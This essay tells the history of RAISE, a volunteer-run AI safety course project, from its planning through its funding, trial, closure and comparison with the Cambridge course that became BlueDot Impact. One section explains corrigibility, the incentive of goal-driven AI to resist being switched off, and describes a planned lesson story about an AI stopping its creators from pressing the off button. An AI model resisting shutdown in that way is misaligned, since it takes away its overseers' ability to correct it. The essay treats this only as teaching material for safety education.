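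Volunteer turnover also hurt quality. An organiser needs to see several pieces of someone's work before knowing how far to trust it. With a steady team, the organiser can later check the reliable people lightly and spend more time on the others. When volunteers leave after a month or two, the organiser has to begin again with strangers. This was especially bad for a course for beginners, who would be unlikely to notice mistakes.

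Alfrink's first lesson in *RAISE post-mortem* was "Don't rely on volunteers". He added that relying on them hadn't worked at least in his case, and that whether it would work depended on the task and on people's incentives. The caveat is fair, since volunteers can do well at jobs they can finish in an afternoon, such as running a meetup. But distilling a research field takes months of study before a person can contribute much, and RAISE could offer neither a salary nor a recognised qualification.

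The team gradually began paying people instead. For most of the first year, the team constantly had to look for money to do this, and Alfrink spent nearly all his time on overhead while others wrote the course, so he still couldn't review much of it.

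## How did the plan change when AASAA became RAISE?

The team took the name RAISE sometime between the announcement and 31 January 2018, seven and a half months later. By then it was giving volunteers a contact address with "raise" in it, according to the edit history of *Road To AI Safety Excellence*. Nobody on the team seems to have posted the exact date or a reason. The plan had moved away from universities by then, and this may well be why the new name dropped "academia", though RAISE is also much easier to say than AASAA.

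### Starting with people who were already persuaded

The project was originally meant for any student, but the team now decided to begin with people who were "philosophically aligned", which seems to have meant people who already accepted the case for worrying about advanced AI. The prerequisites on the wiki page therefore included some reading as well as mathematics. Students were expected to know the work of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*; the "sequences", a very long series of LessWrong essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky; and the popular blog Wait But Why.

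This made the course easier to write, because the first lessons didn't have to argue that there was a problem. It also left out the students Alfrink had hoped to reach through universities, since anyone who has read Bostrom and the sequences has already read a lot about AI safety. The course could still help people who wanted to do research but weren't able to, but it would no longer introduce anyone to the subject.

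In its early 2018 fundraising appeal, the team wrote that academia "wasn't fit" to give the field the attention it deserved. It said its ultimate vision was a campus, not a course. Its ideas included an online hub for study groups, an agency to measure research talent, and free housing for the best students. One reader, who had tried the pilot lesson and liked it, asked why RAISE needed a campus when it could use existing universities.

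Alfrink replied that both approaches were valid, since some people were already settled in academia and others might do even better work outside it. He called the rest of his reply a first attempt, not RAISE's official view. He wrote that every bachelor's degree took three years, however much there was to learn in the subject, and that students got little personal attention and had to put up with petty punishments. He added that academics wanted to write better explanations but had to keep publishing. He guessed that Dutch students worked about 15 hours a week, and thought 60 or more would suit the stakes better. By his account, it took at least five years to get from leaving school to doing useful work, but he thought two might be enough for people who really tried.

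The figures are less damning than they look, because two years at 60 hours a week come to 60% more study time than five years at 15. Alfrink's students would have finished sooner just by studying many more hours a week. They would also have needed someone to pay their rent, since hardly anyone can study for 60 hours a week and keep a job.

Alfrink didn't put much weight on the individual faults. His main complaint was that academia was an old bureaucracy with entrenched interests, where even someone who did all the politics and convinced a few people would "hardly gain any traction". That's a decent reason for a handful of part-time volunteers not to try to reform universities. But in *Announcing AASAA* he had only wanted universities to teach the subject, and a single willing lecturer can be enough for that.

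### How to become a researcher in 2020

The team also wrote a short imaginary account of how someone would enter the field in 2020 if everything went well. It begins with *The Road to Superintelligence*, an article by Tim Urban on Wait But Why that hundreds of thousands of people had read. Readers who want to work on the problem find a link at the end to a series of articles on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and other difficult subjects. The series teaches them the mathematics they need to read AI safety papers. Most students with a technical major can follow the series easily, as can some talented people straight out of high school.

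After Arbital, students go on to the course. It covers technical topics, such as corrigibility and value learning (how an AI system might learn what people want), and a few broader ones, such as how to prevent an arms race. Software marks the assignments, but now and then students get a problem that nobody has solved. In the team's example, students would learn what is wrong with causal decision theory (choose the act with the best effects) and evidential decision theory (choose the act that would be the best news). They would then spend at least ten minutes trying to think of something better.

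Philosophers have argued about this for decades, so few students were likely to contribute anything new in ten minutes. The exercise is more promising as a way to find people who think well on their own, though the recruiter would have had to review many bad decision theories to find them.

Students who finish get a certificate, and they study with others along the way. The team believed that nothing motivates people like being in a room with others who share their goal. Some local study groups already existed, but outsiders had no way of finding them, so RAISE kept a public list that anyone could edit. The list was the easiest part of the plan to provide, and the team could offer it before writing any lessons.

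### From papers to lessons

The team planned three broad parts for the course: agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal AI system would reason and decide), machine learning safety, and AI macrostrategy (the larger questions about how AI will affect the world). It had settled little else, but it chose corrigibility, a topic in agent foundations, as the first unit and intended to reuse whatever process worked.

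A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. This is hard to arrange because a system pursuing almost any goal will usually achieve less of it if it is switched off, and so has a reason to prevent that. The team found nine papers on or near the topic, published between 2008 and 2018. The pilot lesson introduced one of them, *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

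A small example shows that paper's main idea. Suppose a robot can take an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and leaves the off switch alone, an owner who knows what they want will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So a robot designed to help, but unsure how, does best by letting the owner decide. In general, if U is the action's unknown value, the average of max(U, 0) is never less than the larger of U's average and 0.

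The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once. A robot that is certain about U also gains nothing by waiting. A learner can follow this example in a few minutes, but somebody must first understand the paper well enough to find the example and know where it stops working.

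The volunteers' procedure for getting that far had five steps:

1. Members of the study group wrote summaries of the papers.
2. They turned the summaries into mind maps, diagrams of how the ideas in a topic connect.
3. They decided which videos the topic needed and drafted a script for each.
4. Robert Miles, the lecturer, revised the scripts and filmed them in pieces of three to six minutes, ideally after going through each draft with the content developer, once the team had one.
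5. At a separate meeting, members wrote questions about each piece of video and tried to answer one another's. The team added a selection of them to the course.

Miles used a lightboard, a glass board that lets a lecturer write while facing the camera. Alfrink had travelled to London to help build it. The planned corrigibility unit also included a five-minute story about an AI agent that keeps its creators from pressing the off button. An informal lecture would follow, then a text introducing the mathematics, a video of Miles solving example problems, and problems for the student.

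An earlier version of the wiki page describes a different filming process, in which Miles would explain each piece to a small class and its members would rate their understanding from 1 ("Wtf?") to 5 (comfortable explaining it to a class). He would repeat the explanation until everyone reached at least 3 from the lecture alone, and assignments were supposed to bring them all to 4. The team had held at least one such meeting and found that the second attempt was always better than the first. By the end of January 2018, it had dropped these meetings from the page. The study group still tried out the assignments, but its members had spent weeks on the papers and couldn't easily tell what would confuse a beginner. Dropping the meetings was probably a mistake, given how little the team later knew about whether its lessons worked.

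### Five years for the whole field

By early 2018 the group had produced 9 summaries, 4 mind maps, 12 lecture scripts, 4 recorded presentations of papers and one prototype lesson. Alfrink posted a link to the corrigibility material when a reader asked for it, but warned that he hadn't read all of it and didn't necessarily endorse every piece.

The prototype had taken about three months, with each volunteer working roughly four hours a week. The unit needed another six or seven lessons, and the team thought it had already done about 60% of the work on them. At the prototype's pace, finishing each lesson would take 1.2 months, for a total of 7 to 8.5 months. The team estimated six months, which assumed it would work a little faster. It expected that covering all of AI safety would take more than five years, which it considered unacceptable. It wanted to finish a unit in three months at most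 and the entire course in two years.

To finish eight units in two years, the team had to complete one about every three months. The corrigibility unit was going to take about nine months, counting the prototype. At that pace, eight units would take six years, which is consistent with the estimate of more than five years. The team therefore had to become about three times as fast. It also had to finish by early 2020 for anyone to take the route it had imagined for that year.

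Part of the slowness was deliberate. In an early version, the team had copied the structure of existing papers. It came to prefer breaking the ideas down and explaining each one from scratch, as Alfrink had always wanted, because a good explanation can offer shortcuts that the original lacks. This also meant that every lesson was original writing by people who had only just learned the subject.

The team hoped to speed up by paying people. It first aimed to raise $30,000 for the coming year, which would pay for a content developer two days a week, a software developer one day a week, Miles's lectures and one organiser's time, with $2,400 left for other expenses. A second $30,000 would pay for more hours from everyone and for an animator one day a week. Together, the two sums would fund the equivalent of 1.8 full-time workers, not counting Miles, at no more than about $31,000 per full-time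 worker per year. The team thought it could make good use of well over $200,000.

At least two readers wrote that they were donating. LessWrong's moderators, who had a rule against organisational announcements on the front page, moved the appeal to Alfrink's personal blog on the site, where newcomers were less likely to see it.

### Launch, trial and closure

Some prominent AI safety organisations also gave money, because they thought the project could be very valuable, even if it was a gamble. According to *RAISE post-mortem*, the income was enough for about one full-time worker on a low wage, but the team never had more than two months' funding in reserve. About a year into the project, the team moved to the EA Hotel in England, where people working on such projects could live for free. It grew to the equivalent of about four full-time workers and produced lessons much faster.

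On 26 February 2019 the team announced its first release in *RAISE is launching their MVP*. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version that people can use.) The post described two tracks, neither of them on corrigibility. The first, which the team had distilled from papers, covered inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system works out what someone wants by watching what they do. The second covered iterated distillation and amplification. In this proposal a person works with several copies of an AI system to do better than either could alone, developers train a new system to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. The team largely adapted this track from a series of LessWrong posts by the researcher Paul Christiano. The team recommended setting aside a full day a week for each track.

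In April the team tested the course and did not get a positive result. It blamed the design of the trial, which had few participants and widely varying scores. It had tested people only after the lessons, so it couldn't separate what they had learned from what they already knew. A funder had allowed one month for the whole exercise, and judging by the dates of RAISE's lesson posts, the last part of the first track didn't come out until 22 April. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the course worked. The team also knew very little about how much people were using the lessons, because its software couldn't yet collect the data.

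A major research organisation, which asked Alfrink not to name it, then declined to continue its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant request. Alfrink asked what version of RAISE they would pay for. They replied, roughly, that they strongly agreed with the vision, but the course wasn't coming together well enough to be worth continuing. On 3 June 2019 the team announced that it would shift its focus from the course to research and consulting on AI safety education. Readers criticised this heavily, and RAISE closed that month.

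Oliver Habryka, who believed he was the grant-maker behind the new direction, wrote that the team had misunderstood him. He had advised it to work out for itself what had to happen for AI to go well, not to start telling other people. One of his biggest worries had been that RAISE was "trying far too early" to tell people what to learn, before it understood the problems. In a later comment, he wrote that nobody on the team seemed to have done alignment research or to have the technical background it was trying to teach, and he thought this had led it to teach obvious things instead of useful ones. But he had a good impression of Alfrink, thought the project had promise, and added that few people had the skills to carry it out.

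Habryka didn't name any lesson that taught something wrong, and at least one reader who knew the corrigibility papers well had found the pilot a decent introduction. But Alfrink also listed his lack of technical understanding among the project's weaknesses, and another commenter, in notes from the time, described the team as inexperienced for such a difficult project. The earlier grants are weak evidence against this, because the funders had paid small sums to find out whether the team could do it, and at least one of them decided that it couldn't.

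### Why the Cambridge course did better

In 2021, Alfrink compared RAISE with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a Cambridge course, and was surprised that money, time and more senior people didn't seem to explain the difference. He attributed it to the course's use of existing readings, which made it "orders of magnitude easier" to produce.

RAISE had come close to this itself. It published the track adapted from Christiano's posts over three weeks, from 7 to 28 March 2019, and the track distilled from papers over seven weeks. Publication dates don't measure how many hours the work took, but the team had planned from the start for the adapted track to take four weeks and the other about ten.

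In 2017, though, most of the Cambridge readings didn't exist. Of the 27 dated core readings in the seven main weeks of the late 2021 curriculum, 19 are from 2019 or later and only five are from before 2018. Alfrink could have built a course on older texts, such as those in the 80,000 Hours syllabus, but it would have been different and probably harder.

Someone also had to choose the readings, and Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum, had been researching the foundations of the alignment problem and had written one of the core texts. So Alfrink may have been too quick to rule out expertise as an explanation. Ngo had talked to Alfrink about RAISE at the time, and was equally puzzled that the idea of using existing material hadn't occurred to him. Ngo used existing material in his own curriculum because he was copying the format of other effective altruism courses at universities and had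 no time to write much himself.

The Cambridge organisers also taught people in groups. Four to six participants met a facilitator for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks, then worked on a project. One of the organisers later put the completion rate at 75% to 80%, compared with about 20% for typical online courses. RAISE had wanted study groups too, but it spent most of its effort on videos and exercises for people to work through on their own.

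The organisers continued the course under the name BlueDot Impact. They accepted 342 people in 2022, at a cost of £440 each. The share of participants working on AI safety later rose from 5% to 37%, an increase of 105 people, but an evaluation attributed only about 20 of them directly to the course, or roughly one for every £7,500 spent. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us* in late November 2026, more than 10,000 people had taken its free courses, which now also cover AI governance and biosecurity. It had 20 staff and had raised $71 million, over 2,000 times RAISE's first target.
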